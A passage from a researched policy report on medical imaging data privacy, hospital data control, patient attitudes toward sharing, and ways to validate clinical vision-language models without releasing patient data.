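Safe Harbor allows a hospital to publish every fact in the table. Before running any model, a hospital planning a release can count how many patients share each combination of facts. If the groups are too small, it could drop the year or widen the age bands.

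The attacker needs a lot of information, namely the X-rays, the reports and the matching facts for both. The attack also weakens as the number of reports grows. With sex, age band and direction known, 67.7% of the 100 most confident matches were right when the attacker searched only the test reports, but 37.2% were right in a search of the whole dataset's reports. Rewording the reports with a language model did not help, and on ReXGradient it raised the attack's success rate. Replacing each report with fixed sentences about 14 findings cut the rate to 2.0%, but it also removed most of what makes a report useful.

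An attacker who matches an X-ray to a report with a name on it learns whose X-ray it is, but already knew that person's diagnosis from the report. If the report has no name, the attacker gets a fuller description of someone still unidentified.

### What differential privacy protects

Differential privacy, which Haibe-Kains and colleagues had suggested as a safeguard for Google's breast screening model, puts a number on how much any one record can change the finished model. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ by one record, M the training procedure and S any set of possible results. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

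$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

Smaller values of ε mean stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient was in the training set. Ignoring δ, seeing the model can raise that to at most 58% if ε is 0.34, or 88% if ε is 2. Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023) note that the same guarantee also limits attempts to reconstruct the original images. To provide this guarantee, developers cap the influence of each training example on each update and then add random noise.

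In the first version of their study, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues froze BioViL-T's encoders and retrained only the projection layers that produce the matching vectors, using differential privacy with ε = 0.34. On MIMIC-CXR, with 10,000 candidate reports, the rate of correct top matches fell by 61.8%, from 0.496% to 0.190%. The average AUROC of simple image classifiers across 14 findings fell only from 79.63% to 79.43%. This looked like a way to make a released VLM safer with little retraining and little loss of performance.

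The revised version undermines that conclusion. The team trained new projection layers for longer, with ε at 1.99, and tested them against the attacker who knows sex, age band and direction. Of the 100 most confident matches on MIMIC-CXR, 22.2% were correct with the original public model, 46.7% with the privately trained layers and 62.9% with similar layers trained without noise. Training on more pairs improved the matching, and the noise may have cancelled only part of the improvement. The later result shows that differential privacy cannot be relied on to reduce linkage, but it does not show that the 61.8% was wrong, because the two versions differ in the layers, the training and the attack.

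Differential privacy limits what a model reveals about a record it trained on, but the model can still become good at matching X-rays with reports in general, including those of patients who were never in the training set.

The guarantee has other gaps. It covers only the projection layers, so it does not protect patients whose scans trained the encoders. An attacker can also replace the private layers with new ones trained on public pairs, which raised the rate of correct matches to 81.9%. The guarantee also applies to each image rather than each patient, and one MIMIC-CXR patient had 124 images. For that patient the formula gives an ε of about 247, which is too large to give meaningful protection. Knolle and colleagues found the same problem when they trained their models with strong protection for each record. Some patients with several records were easier to detect than the guarantee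 for a single record allows, so Knolle and colleagues recommend applying the guarantee to each patient instead.

Finally, the standard calculation of ε does not hold for the usual contrastive loss. Each report serves as a wrong answer for every other X-ray in the batch, so removing one patient changes the loss for all the others. The revised study had to use a fixed set of wrong answers from other patients. Developers who claim a differentially private VLM should say how they dealt with this.

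### How much weight to give the risk

All of these results come from experiments on data the researchers already had. They show what an attacker could do, but they do not document harm to any patient from a research imaging release. The cancelled NIH release was a near miss. Known cases are a poor measure of harm, though, because a patient whose insurer had matched an old X-ray would probably never find out. Criminals also have easier ways to get medical data than matching scans. The 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, a US company that processes medical claims, exposed records on about 190 million people.

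The best argument for caution is that nobody can undo a release. The NIH published ChestX-ray14 in 2017, and by 2021 Packhäuser and colleagues could tell whether two of its X-rays came from the same patient. Withdrawing the dataset then would not have deleted the copies people had already downloaded. A hospital deciding today has to consider what software might be able to do in 2040, and its patients could be harmed if it guesses wrong.

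The NIH has shared genetic data through its dbGaP database for almost twenty years, even though a genome identifies a person more surely than an X-ray does, reveals information about their relatives and never changes. Researchers have identified participants in the 1000 Genomes Project from public records, although *The Open Brain Consent* argues that the risk can still count as low because the work took specialist skill. To get data from dbGaP, applicants and their institutions sign an agreement not to identify anyone, and a committee reviews each request. The NIH can suspend researchers who break the rules. In 2008 it put summary statistics behind the same checks, after researchers showed that these could reveal whether a known person had taken part in a study. It reopened most of them in 2018.

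The comparison with genetic data favours sharing scans, with some conditions. An attacker can look up named DNA on public genealogy sites, but there is no public register of named chest X-rays. The NIH's dbGaP database works because the agency knows who has the data and can punish misuse. It is therefore a good precedent for credentialed access to scans and reports, particularly if hospitals remove faces and publish fewer facts about each patient. It is less relevant to open downloads and to model weights, which often come with a licence but no check on who downloads them.

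## Who controls hospital data, and why do they keep it closed?

A hospital may refuse to share its scans even when it could do so under strict conditions, as the NIH does with genetic data. Some of the reasons involve money, legal risk or reputation, and would remain even if there were no privacy risk.

Whoever holds the records usually decides whether to share them. In the United States, the federal rules on research with human subjects do not apply to de-identified data, so a hospital can license it to a company without asking the patients. *Should Board Members be Prohibited from Investing in or Holding Board Positions*, an article from NYSSTLC, a technology law centre at Syracuse University, explains these rules. In ProPublica's *Sloan Kettering Cozy Deal With Start-Up Paige.AI Ignites New Uproar*, Alexander Capron, who teaches medical ethics at the University of Southern California,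 says that courts have generally ruled against patients who claim ownership in disputes over human tissue.

### Memorial Sloan Kettering and Paige

Paige.AI, a start-up that builds software to detect cancer on tissue slides, launched in February 2018 with $25 million in venture capital and an eight-year exclusive licence to the 25-million-slide archive of Memorial Sloan Kettering (MSK), a non-profit cancer centre in New York. In return for the licence, MSK received about 9% of the company. Paige's three founders were a member of MSK's board, the chairman of its pathology department and the head of one of its laboratories. Three other MSK board members invested in the company.

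MSK cited cost as its reason. Gregory Raskin, its vice president of technology development, called the project "an incredibly expensive undertaking", and officials said they had turned to board members only after failing to interest outside investors. But MSK had not asked for an independent valuation or invited competing bids. The pathology chairman told colleagues that MSK had twice refused Google's requests for access to the slides, while MSK's honorary chairman said there had never been serious talks. It is unclear whether MSK could have got a better price, or a deal that left the archive open to others.

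The pathologists objected that the founders would profit from diagnoses their department had made over 60 years. Some patients were uneasy too. According to Raskin, 30% to 40% of MSK's patients typically do not consent to sharing. The pathology chairman said MSK would remove personal information from those patients' images and notes, which suggests Paige could still use them. MSK's leaders later said they removed identifiers from everything they shared. If so, refusing consent may have made no difference to what Paige received.

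After the reporting, the pathology chairman said he would give up his stake. MSK barred board members from investing in new companies that came out of the centre, but the ban did not cover Paige.

Tempus, a US company that sells cancer tests and data, bought Paige in August 2025 for $81.25 million, mostly in its own shares (Tempus, 2025). By then Paige had almost 7 million digitized slides and the first AI application in pathology cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). At that price a 9% stake would be worth about $7.3 million, though later investors had probably diluted MSK's share. Tempus's chief executive credited Paige's relationship with MSK for much of the dataset. Tempus did not say whether the exclusive licence would continue. If the licence began at Paige's launch, it would have expired in early 2026.

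Hospitals have an obvious commercial motive to keep control of their data. Tempus earned $316.4 million from data and applications in 2025 and ended the year with over $1.1 billion in contracts still to be fulfilled, though the company as a whole lost $245 million. In *Your medical records are becoming an AI gold mine* (Liberman, 2026), the director of Rambam hospital in Israel says that a major hospital's most valuable asset may now be its information, ahead of its scanners and buildings. The article was a collaboration with the hospital, which has an interest in promoting that view.

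### Legal risk in the NHS

DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, worked with London's Royal Free hospital trust on managing acute kidney injury. *Privacy and artificial intelligence* (Murdoch, 2021) recounts criticism that patients had no say in how the partners used their records. A senior adviser to England's health department said that DeepMind had obtained the records on an "inappropriate legal basis". Google later took direct control of DeepMind's app, which by Murdoch's account moved control of the stored data from Britain to the United States.

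Researchers from two London universities trained Foresight, a model that predicts a patient's next medical events, on de-identified records of about 57 million people in England. They worked inside a secure NHS system, and NHS staff checked any results before they left it. The project still led to a dispute, though not one involving a technology company. Family doctors (GPs) are the legal controllers of their patients' records and have to answer for how others use them. In Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*, the doctors' union (the BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners say they did not know that data collected for Covid-19 research was being used to train an AI model. They asked NHS England to refer itself to the privacy regulator.

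NHS England replied that a GP advisory group had reviewed the data sharing agreement. NHS England still paused the project in June 2025 while its data protection officer investigated, according to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). The GPs complained about permission and purpose and did not allege a leak, so technical security could not have settled the complaint.

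Control over records also gives doctors bargaining power. In *GPs in England say progress made but government offer is insufficient*, the British Medical Association recommends that practices focus their collective action in a 2026 contract dispute on agreements to share patient data. The union says patient groups would probably welcome more transparency, but it also wants concessions on the contract.

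These cases give a hospital's lawyers an easy reason to refuse to share data, because sharing can lead to an investigation if something goes wrong and refusing rarely has any consequence.

### Preparation, reputation and publishing first

Glass slides must be scanned, matched to diagnoses and stripped of identifiers before they can be used as a dataset. Somebody has to pay for this work and for storage, even if the hospital then gives the data away, as Stanford did with CheXpert Plus. When MSK made its deal with Paige, about five years of its slides were digital, and Paige obtained the right to digitize millions more.

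Fear of embarrassment is harder to document, because a hospital is unlikely to announce that it is withholding data to stop outsiders from finding mistakes. The closest case is again MSK, which had planned a fundraising campaign about its AI research called "Harnessing Big Data". KFF Health News' *Sloan Kettering Pivots Away From Highlighting Artificial Intelligence In Fundraising Campaign* reports that the centre abruptly changed the theme during the controversy, which involved both Paige and the chief medical officer's failure to disclose industry payments. The episode shows that a hospital will avoid a subject that has become embarrassing, but not that it will withhold data to avoid embarrassment.

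Wu and colleagues blame researchers' reluctance to share data on the pressure to "publish or perish", which rewards writing the next paper more than making the last one reusable. A team that has spent years collecting scans may also want to publish several papers before competitors can use them. Aggarwal, Farag and colleagues (2021) release the survey data from *Patient Perceptions on Data Sharing and Applying Artificial Intelligence to Health Care* only on request. Applicants must submit a study protocol and an analysis plan to a committee that includes the research team. Privacy may be part of the reason, but the arrangement also gives the researchers a say in who can check their work.

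### Do 89% of patients object?

Wu and colleagues write that over 89% of patients oppose sharing their data for secondary use, meaning uses other than their own care. They cite Murdoch, but that figure does not appear in Murdoch's article. Murdoch reports that in a 2018 survey of 4,000 American adults, 11% were willing to share health data with technology companies and 72% with physicians. The 89% probably comes from subtracting that 11% from 100%.

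Rock Health, a US firm that invests in digital health, describes the survey in *Beyond wellness for the healthy*. The 89% reported there is the share of respondents who had used a digital health tool. Rock Health surveyed adults in general, not patients, and the 11% figure for willingness applies only to technology companies. The other respondents may have been unsure rather than unwilling.

Becker's Hospital Review's *Who do patients want to share health data with?* reports that 44% of respondents in the 2017 round of the same survey were willing to share data with a research institution. The question covered data "such as medical records, genetic information or physical activity data". Rock Health reports that willingness to share with the most trusted recipients, including research institutions, fell in 2018. The survey therefore shows limited support for sharing data with researchers,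 but far less than 89% opposition.

Aggarwal and colleagues asked 408 patients at a London teaching hospital how likely they would be to let medical researchers use their anonymized health information. They asked separately about the NHS, universities and commercial organizations. Surveys in other countries asked different questions:

- *Sharing Government Health Data With the Private Sector* asked Australians whether they agreed with the government giving their health information to private companies, with drug companies and device makers as examples.
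- *Advancing artificial intelligence ethics in health and genomics* asked South Koreans about providing personal data to third parties for future health AI.
- *Health data sharing in Germany* asked about medical research and listed possible recipients.

| Survey | Recipient | Willing to share |
|---|---|---|
| Rock Health, US, 2018 | Physicians | 72% |
| | Technology companies | 11% |
| Becker's Hospital Review, US, 2017 | Research institutions | 44% |
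| | Drug companies | 21% |
| Aggarwal and colleagues, London, 2018 | NHS | 78% |
| | Universities | 66% |
| | Commercial organizations | 26% |
| *Health data sharing in Germany* | Public research institutions | 43% |
| | Private research institutions | 29% |
| *Advancing artificial intelligence ethics in health and genomics*, South Korea | Third parties, for health AI (medical records) | 73% |
| *Sharing Government Health Data With the Private Sector*, Australia | Private companies | 50–60%, depending on purpose |

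The surveys asked different questions, so differences between countries are hard to interpret. Comparisons within each survey are more reliable, and they show that people care a great deal about who receives the data. Some people who don't agree to share are unsure rather than opposed. In London, 40% said they were unlikely to allow sharing with commercial organizations and 34% were unsure, so even there the objectors were a minority. In Germany, however, 66% were unwilling to share with technology companies.

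In London, more than 70% of patients were comfortable giving university researchers their radiology data, but only 51% were comfortable sharing free-text clinical notes. This matters for VLMs because they need both images and text, and a radiology report is closer to a clinical note than an X-ray is. While 84% supported an anonymized dataset for AI research at Imperial College London, only 56% supported transferring their data there if there was "a very small chance" of re-identification. The second question is more realistic because no release of scans and reports can eliminate that chance.

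The London survey probably overstates support for AI research on health data. The Imperial researchers recruited people in waiting rooms and wards, and those who agreed to fill in a form about research may be friendlier to it than most. The reported 87.4% support also comes only from the 206 patients who already knew something about machine learning, 180 of whom were in favour, although the abstract gives it as 357 of all 408 patients. The other half of the sample might have been less enthusiastic.

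### The case for proprietary data

The best argument for keeping data proprietary is that some datasets would not otherwise exist. The company Bioptimus trained its pathology encoder H-optimus-1 on more than a million slides from over 800,000 patients and 4,000 clinical centres. TCGA, the main public collection, covers about 11,000 patients. If Bioptimus had to publish its slides, competitors could train on them without sharing the cost, and the next company would have less reason to collect any. Bioptimus does let academics use the finished model, so outsiders can still benefit from the closed data.

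Regulators also judge a medical product by how well it works. The FDA authorized Paige's software even though its training slides were proprietary. A patient whose cancer the software detects benefits whether or not another laboratory could rebuild it, and publishing the slides would not by itself show that the software was safe.

This argument is strongest for data that a company has paid to collect, and weaker for a hospital archive, where much of the expensive work was done before any investor arrived. MSK's pathologists had examined the slides to treat patients, and patients, insurers and taxpayers had paid for that care. In the NHS, taxpayers paid for nearly all such care. Paige's investors could fairly expect a return on scanning and software, but that does not give them a claim to the whole archive. MSK accepted part of this point when it left slides from federally funded research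 out of the exclusive deal.

Patients also complain that a general consent to research barely covers exclusive access. Someone who agrees to help cancer research might reasonably expect many researchers to benefit, but one company got the right to exclude the rest, and a second company then bought that company. MSK has not published its consent form, so outsiders cannot check what its patients agreed to.

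Closed data also favours organizations that already have a lot of it. A university cannot easily sign contracts with 4,000 clinical centres, and another organization's exclusive licence would shut it out of an archive even if it could pay. Tempus says it bought Paige partly to enlarge its own dataset, so the slides are now part of a larger private collection.

How much this harms competition depends on how much the extra data helps. Bioptimus expanded its training set from over 500,000 slides to over a million, and its model's average score on a gene-activity benchmark rose only from 0.413 to 0.422. The new model also had other changes, which may explain part of that gain. An encoder trained on 12,000 public slides had already come close to the best private ones on common tasks. Private archives may matter more for rare diseases and brain scans, where public data is scarce. Exclusive contracts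 would also harm other researchers most in those areas.

The investment argument supports letting a company charge for data it has prepared, or use it alone for a limited time. The argument is much weaker for MSK's deal, because the archive already existed, the licence was exclusive for eight years, and MSK never tested whether anyone would have accepted less.

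## Can a result be verified without releasing the data?

A hospital that will not publish its archive can still let outsiders check results based on it. It can license the data to approved researchers, let them work with it on the hospital's own computers, run other people's models on it, or publish only a model's answers. Most of these arrangements allow some external validation, but few would let an outsider reproduce a clinical VLM, because that requires the training data as well as the test data.

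### Controlled access to OPTIMAM

OPTIMAM, the mammography database behind Google's British results, has grown to about 7 million images from roughly 470,000 people, according to Cancer Research Horizons' *OPTIMAM CRH Deck 2025* (2025). The Royal Surrey NHS trust runs the database with support from Cancer Research UK, whose commercial arm is Cancer Research Horizons.

Companies, academic centres and non-profits can all apply for the images. An applicant first fills in an online form. The database team then sends a longer application, which asks for a description of the study in technical and lay terms, a list of the data needed and an explanation of how patients might benefit. If a steering committee approves the application, the applicant signs a licence and collects the images from Google's cloud storage. Kelly and colleagues say that application, review and agreement take 2 to 12 weeks,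 depending on how much the applicant wants to change the standard contract.

The licence is non-exclusive, covers only the approved purpose and typically lasts three years. The company owns any intellectual property it creates. Unlike Memorial Sloan Kettering's eight-year exclusive deal with Paige, these terms let a health service work with companies without shutting others out. By about 2021, more than 40 academic and commercial groups were using the database, according to Cancer Research Horizons' *Speaking a thousand words*.

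An approved researcher can train a new model on the images (replication) or test an existing one on images from hospitals that its developers did not use (external validation). Reproducing the original result is harder because the Royal Surrey keeps adding images, so a team that asks for the same data three years later will get a different set unless the original researchers kept a list of the cases. The team would also need the original code.

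Someone who only wants to check another group's result must present the check as a benefit to patients, which a sceptical committee might not accept. Royal Surrey staff also co-wrote Google's 2026 studies, so anyone who wants to check those studies must get a licence from one of the parties. There is no evidence that the trust has ever blocked such a request.

### Secure research environments

In a secure research environment, the data stays on the hospital's or health service's computers and approved analysts log in from outside. Several NHS organizations in England run one. The application is similar to OPTIMAM's. OneLondon's *London SDE Data Access Request Form Template* (2026) requires 300 to 700 words on the project's purpose, an account of the public benefit, and a lay summary that OneLondon publishes if it accepts the project. At Imperial College Healthcare in London, a committee meets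 monthly, and NIHR Imperial Biomedical Research Centre's *Key information to support your application* says a project may need further review if data will leave the trust. Barts Health's *Data Access Request Application* lets applicants ask to analyse the data elsewhere, but also mentions charges and an agreement on how to divide any value from the data.

Once approved, the analyst uploads code, runs it and asks to take the results out. Staff check the results before releasing them, as they did for Foresight, a model trained on the records of 57 million people in England.

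In theory, the best arrangement for reproduction is for the hospital to keep a frozen copy of the data and the original code, so that a second team can rerun the code on the data without anything leaving the building. Some hospitals also publish a list of projects, so outsiders can see who has used the data. Oxford University Hospitals, for example, lists a study of sepsis alerts under a five-year agreement signed in 2021.

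Analysis inside a secure data environment works less well for VLMs. Training MedGPT-oss took two weeks on eight B200 processors, and an environment built for statistics on patient records may have nothing comparable. Checking results before release is a bigger problem. Staff can look over a table and remove any group small enough to identify someone, but they have no equally simple way to check billions of weights. Knolle and colleagues found that a trained model can expose a few patients far more than the average suggests. If staff refuse to release the weights, nobody can test the model at another hospital. Testing a company's model inside the environment also requires the company to put its weights there, which it may be unwilling to do.

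### Europe and South Korea

The European Health Data Space (EHDS), an EU regulation, will require countries to let approved researchers and companies analyse health records without releasing the records. *The European Health Data Space moves European competitiveness from myth to market*, from the European Observatory on Health Systems and Policies, explains that the regulation covers both the use of records to treat patients and their "secondary use" for purposes such as research. For secondary use, each country sets up a health data access body. Hospitals must tell this body what data they hold, and researchers and companies apply to it for a permit, which it normally has three months to decide on. Permit holders work in a secure environment and may take out only anonymous results. Permits can cover training and testing algorithms, including those in medical devices. Patients can opt out.

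Hospitals will no longer be able to ignore inconvenient requests, because an access body will decide them instead. A researcher who wants to check a published result could apply for the same records that the original team used. Companies may get more protection, since the access body can refuse a request that would seriously endanger trade secrets. It is also unsettled whether a trained model counts as an anonymous result. If European regulators judge this model by model, as they have advised, some developers will not be allowed to export their weights.

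None of this is available yet. The regulation came into force in March 2025, and its rules on secondary use apply from March 2029 for most data, including electronic health records, and from March 2031 for genomic data and a few other categories. The European Commission still has to write much of the technical detail. forschungsdaten.info's *EU-Kommission* reports that the Commission has asked for comments on draft requirements for HealthData@EU, the network that will connect the national bodies.

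SHAIPED, a €4 million project with partners in 11 member states, is working out how the access bodies can help developers of AI medical devices. Its researchers are studying how device makers get certified, then trying out procedures on real cases, partly with synthetic data. The project ends in 2028, a year before the bodies have to start issuing most permits. The budget is small for the task, but hospitals and developers will need worked examples by then.

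South Korea already has a broadly similar scheme. Its health ministry designated 45 hospitals to supply data for companies' AI development and has now extended their role to testing products, as 배 reports in *의료데이터 중심병원 45곳, 데이터 제공부터 의료 AI 현장 검증 수행* (2026). Doctors and nurses at the hospitals try the products in their daily work and judge how well they perform.

This could be a good source of external validation, but only if the hospital that tests a product did not also supply its training data. Google's test had this weakness, because Google had also trained on images from the British screening service where it ran the test. With 45 hospitals, the ministry could easily require companies to train at some and test at others. Publishing failures as well as successes would matter just as much.

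### Hidden test sets

A third party can also keep the test data private and run everyone's models on it. ReXrank, a public ranking of models that write chest X-ray reports, works this way. Developers first score their model on the MIMIC-CXR test set with a published script. They then submit the model to the organisers at Harvard, who score it on 10,000 private studies from 67 US sites.

*Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) describes the first ReXrank challenge, which compared 24 models between December 2024 and March 2025. On normal X-rays, Microsoft's MAIRA-2 wrote reports with no significant error 92% of the time. On abnormal X-rays, the best model, MedVersa, did so 43% of the time. The paper calls these reports "error-free", which is too generous. By a stricter measure, the share with no error that would call for action, MedVersa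 scored only 11.7%. Newer models have since done better, but the gap between normal and abnormal X-rays shows that an average score can be misleading.

The results also varied widely between sites. Among the 30 sites the organisers compared, MedVersa ranked first at several and between 17th and 20th at three others. A team with access to only one of those hospitals could have concluded that MedVersa was the best model available or one of the worst.

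The organisers were not neutral, however, because several of them had built MedVersa. Developers of MAIRA-2, Libra, CXRMate and other entries were also among the paper's authors. This doesn't mean that anyone cheated, but a hidden test is more convincing when the people who hold it have no competing model.

A second problem arose in May 2025, when Zhang and colleagues released ReXGradient-160K, a public dataset from the same supplier as the hidden set, and developers such as Liu and colleagues began training on it. If the published patient counts are right, most patients in the hidden set also appear in the public data. The organisers could settle this by reporting how many patients are in both. The 24 models in the first challenge were finished before the public release, so the overlap should not affect their scores.

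Even when the test data stay hidden, a team can get an inflated score by submitting many models and keeping the best result. Suppose a team has 100 versions of a model, each right on 80% of patients, and the hidden test has 1,000 cases. Chance alone moves each score by about 1.3 points, and the best of 100 independent scores would be about 83%. With only five submissions, the best would be about 81.5%. The chest X-ray competition CXR-LT limited teams to five submissions in its final test phase and kept that leaderboard private (CXR-LT, 2024).

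The teams in CXR-LT downloaded the test images and uploaded predictions, so only the labels were secret. This lets a company keep its model private, but a team could pay a radiologist to label the images. ReXrank avoids that problem by keeping the test images private too, but then outsiders cannot check its reference reports for mistakes. Such mistakes may be as common as those Kontogeorgis and colleagues found in a public dataset.

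### Sending the model to the hospitals

Federated learning was designed for hospitals that want to train a model together without pooling their records.

1. A coordinator sends the same starting model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains it for a while on its own patients.
3. The hospitals send back the changed weights and keep the records.
4. The coordinator averages the weights, sends out the new version and starts again.

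In the standard version, larger hospitals count for more:

$$w = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_k$$

Here w_k is the set of weights from hospital k, n_k is its number of training cases and n is the total. If a hospital with 8,000 cases moves one weight to 0.50 and another with 2,000 cases moves it to 0.70, the new value is 0.54.

Federated learning works at a reasonable scale. In the EXAM study of 2021, 20 institutions used it to train a model that predicted how much oxygen Covid-19 patients would need, and the model's average AUROC was 16% higher than that of models trained at a single site. A later project on brain tumours involved 71 sites and 6,314 patients. Both models were much smaller than a modern VLM. Contrastive training is also harder with this method because each hospital can compare an X-ray only with its own reports. This stops the model from using a hospital's writing style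 to pick the right report, but a small hospital may not have enough image-report pairs for a useful batch.

Federated training makes closed data easier to use, but it doesn't help anyone check that data. No one, including the coordinator, can look at all the training cases. If one hospital's software reversed black and white, as happened with four X-rays in Kozłowski's pilot, the error would be averaged into the shared model and the other hospitals would probably never know. Reproducing the result would require every hospital to take part again with the same records. The weights that hospitals send back can also reveal information about their patients. Differential privacy reduces that risk but also lowers accuracy.

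Federated evaluation is much more useful for verification. A coordinator sends out a finished model, and each hospital runs it on its own labelled cases and returns only the scores. MedPerf, an open platform for federated evaluation, was used to test 41 tumour-outlining models at 32 healthcare sites. Such a test counts as external validation if the sites supplied no training data.

The hospitals should return counts and not only AUROCs. Suppose one hospital's model scores are 0.4 for a diseased patient and 0.2 for a healthy one, and another's are 0.8 and 0.6. The AUROC is 1.0 at each hospital but 0.75 across all four patients, because the healthy patient at the second hospital scores higher than the diseased patient at the first. No single threshold would separate diseased from healthy patients at both hospitals. Google's breast screening system had a similar problem in its London trial run.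 Counts of flagged patients at several thresholds would reveal such problems.

Hospitals can also share a few scans each. The MAIDA project coordinates data sharing among 69 hospitals in 28 countries, with about 100 scans from each setting. That is far too few to train a VLM or to measure a model's performance precisely at any one hospital. If 10 of the 100 patients have a disease and the model finds eight of them, its true sensitivity there could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The scans from all the hospitals together would make a good external test.

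### Synthetic patients

A developer can train a generator on real scans and reports, then release artificial ones. Outsiders can use these to check that the code runs, handles the files correctly and splits training and test patients as described. Haibe-Kains and colleagues suggested something like this to Google in 2020. Artificial X-rays might well have exposed the reversed images in Kozłowski's pilot.

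Synthetic datasets cannot confirm a published score. A model's accuracy on synthetic patients depends on what the generator learned about disease. If the generator never learned to produce a small pneumothorax, its scans cannot test whether the model can find one. Generators can also memorise training scans, and if one reproduces a rare patient's scan almost exactly, releasing the synthetic set exposes that patient's data.

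Synthetic data is most useful for preparing an analysis that will then be run on real data. England's cancer registry has an artificial version called the Simulacrum. Researchers write and debug their code on it, and analysts at the registry can then run the finished code on the real records and send back the results. A hospital could offer the same service to anyone who wanted to rerun a published test, without showing them any patient's scans.

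### Releasing only predictions and labels

The cheapest arrangement is a file with one row per patient, giving the model's score and the correct answer. Here is an invented example with eight women and a cancer detector, including the decision of a human reader:

| Woman | Model's score | Cancer | Reader recalled her |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.81 | No | No |
| C | 0.74 | Yes | No |
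| D | 0.55 | No | Yes |
| E | 0.40 | Yes | No |
| F | 0.33 | No | No |
| G | 0.20 | No | No |
| H | 0.08 | No | No |

The model gives the higher score to the woman with cancer in 12 of the 15 possible pairs of one woman with cancer and one without, so its AUROC is 0.80. At a threshold of 0.5, its sensitivity is 2 out of 3 and its specificity is 3 out of 5. At 0.7, its sensitivity is unchanged and its specificity rises to 4 out of 5. The reader's specificity is also 4 out of 5, but the reader found only one of the three cancers. The model's average score is 0.50, although 38% of the women have cancer, so the scores are too high to read as probabilities.

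If woman B did have cancer and everyone missed it, the AUROC with the correct label would be 0.94. An outsider could not detect the missed cancer from the table.

| Can an outsider work it out from the file? | Answer |
|---|---|
| AUROC, and the margin of error around it | Yes |
| Sensitivity, specificity and F1 at any threshold | Yes |
| Whether the scores work as probabilities | Yes |
| Comparison with human readers | Yes, if the file includes their decisions |
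| Results by hospital, scanner or age group | Only if the file has those columns, which raise the privacy risk |
| Whether the labels are right | No |
| Whether test patients were also in the training data | No |
| Whether the model used the image | No |
| How it would do on new patients | No |

Such a file would resolve some of the doubts about MedGemma 1.5. Its accuracy on Google's private CT test rose by 2.9 points, or about 36 of 1,229 cases. If only one of the old and new models was right on 100 cases, the new one was right on 68 and the old one on 32, a split that is very unlikely to be chance. If there were 500 such cases, the split was 268 to 232, which could easily be chance. Google could publish a list of which cases each model got right without revealing anything about a patient.

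Verifying a result without releasing the data is harder for models that write reports. The model's prediction describes the patient, and the correct answer is the radiologist's report, so releasing both means releasing the reports. A developer could instead publish each report's scores and number of errors. Data agreements may limit even this, as ReXGradient's limits summary tables.

### Reporting rules

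Researchers can follow reporting checklists by describing their data without sharing it. TRIPOD+AI, for studies of prediction models, covers where the data came from, how the researchers chose patients, and whether the data and code are available. CLAIM, for AI in medical imaging, includes a statement on the availability of the software, the model and the data. A paper can satisfy the availability items in both by stating that these materials are not available.

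Both checklists have little to say about prompts and other features of generative models. Mese, Akinci D’Antonoli and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)*, set out to fill that gap with 44 items. Several would have helped with problems in this report:

- the name, version, licence and type of access for each dataset
- when the dataset became public, because a model may have absorbed it in earlier training
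- how much of the data is synthetic, and how the researchers generated it
- how they kept training and test cases apart, for example by patient
- whether code, data and weights are available, with links, or a reason if they are not

Reporting the version number alone would remove much of the confusion over MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. But researchers fill in a checklist based on what they believe they did. Kozłowski believed the pilot had compared two prompts, and would have ticked the item on prompts in good faith.

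It is also unclear how demanding the drafting process was. All 39 items in the first draft passed the first vote, by 54 experts, and all 13 items in the second round also passed. About two thirds of the group were specialists in AI for radiology, and half came from Germany or the United States. Mese and colleagues acknowledge that this may introduce bias, and they did not test the checklist with outside users before publishing it.

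The evidence that checklists change practice is weak. The best test is IICARus, a trial from another field in which the journal *PLOS ONE* randomly chose which animal researchers had to submit a completed reporting checklist. No paper in either group fully complied with it. By contrast, two thirds of the deep learning studies in *Radiology* provided code when the journal required them to disclose it. The sample is small, but it suggests that editors achieve more with one requirement they can check by clicking a link than with a 44-item checklist.

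### What device regulators see

Regulators can demand information that companies do not publish. In the United States, most AI imaging products reach the market after the company shows the FDA that they are as safe and effective as a product already on sale. The company describes its training data and submits the results of tests on separate patients. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that companies give the source, size and demographics of the training and test data, explain who labelled the cases, and show that they kept the two sets apart. Reviewers work mainly from the company's documents and do not normally receive the training images or retrain the model, so they are more likely to miss an accidental overlap between training and test patients than one the company discloses.

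The public gets a summary, usually a few pages long, that generally covers the test results but includes little about the training data. For 93 of the 130 AI devices the FDA had cleared by 2020, the public documents did not report an evaluation at more than one site.

In the EU, makers of most diagnostic software submit their technical documentation to a notified body, a private organization that a national authority has approved to assess devices. The documentation stays confidential. EU law requires a public summary of safety and performance only for implants and the highest-risk devices, which leaves out most imaging software.

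The EU's AI Act contains a much stronger power, which would let a notified body demand full access to the training, validation and test data where its assessment required it. The Act's duties for AI in products such as medical devices do not apply before August 2028, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed regulating medical devices mainly under their own law instead. Even if the power survives, only the notified body would see the data.

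The table shows which checks each arrangement allows an outsider to make.

| Arrangement | Reproduction | Replication | External validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access (OPTIMAM) | With the original case list and code | Yes | Yes, with a working copy of the model |
| Secure research environment | Yes, if it keeps the data and code and has enough computing power | Yes, but the weights may have to stay inside | Yes, if the model's owner allows it in |
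| European Health Data Space (from 2029) | Possibly, by applying for the same records | Yes, with the same limit on weights | Yes, if the model's owner allows it in |
| South Korea's data hospitals | Not established | Possibly, for approved developers | Yes, at hospitals that supplied no training data |
| Hidden test set (ReXrank) | No | No | Yes, if no training data came from the same patients or hospitals |
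| Federated training | Only if every hospital takes part again | Yes, with new hospitals | No |
| Federated evaluation | No | No | Yes |
| Synthetic patients | Of the code's behaviour, not the score | No | No |
| Predictions and labels | Of the statistics only | No | No |
| Reporting checklist | No, but it helps people who have the data | Helps with repeating the method | No |
| Device regulator's review | No | No | No; the regulator sees the company's tests |
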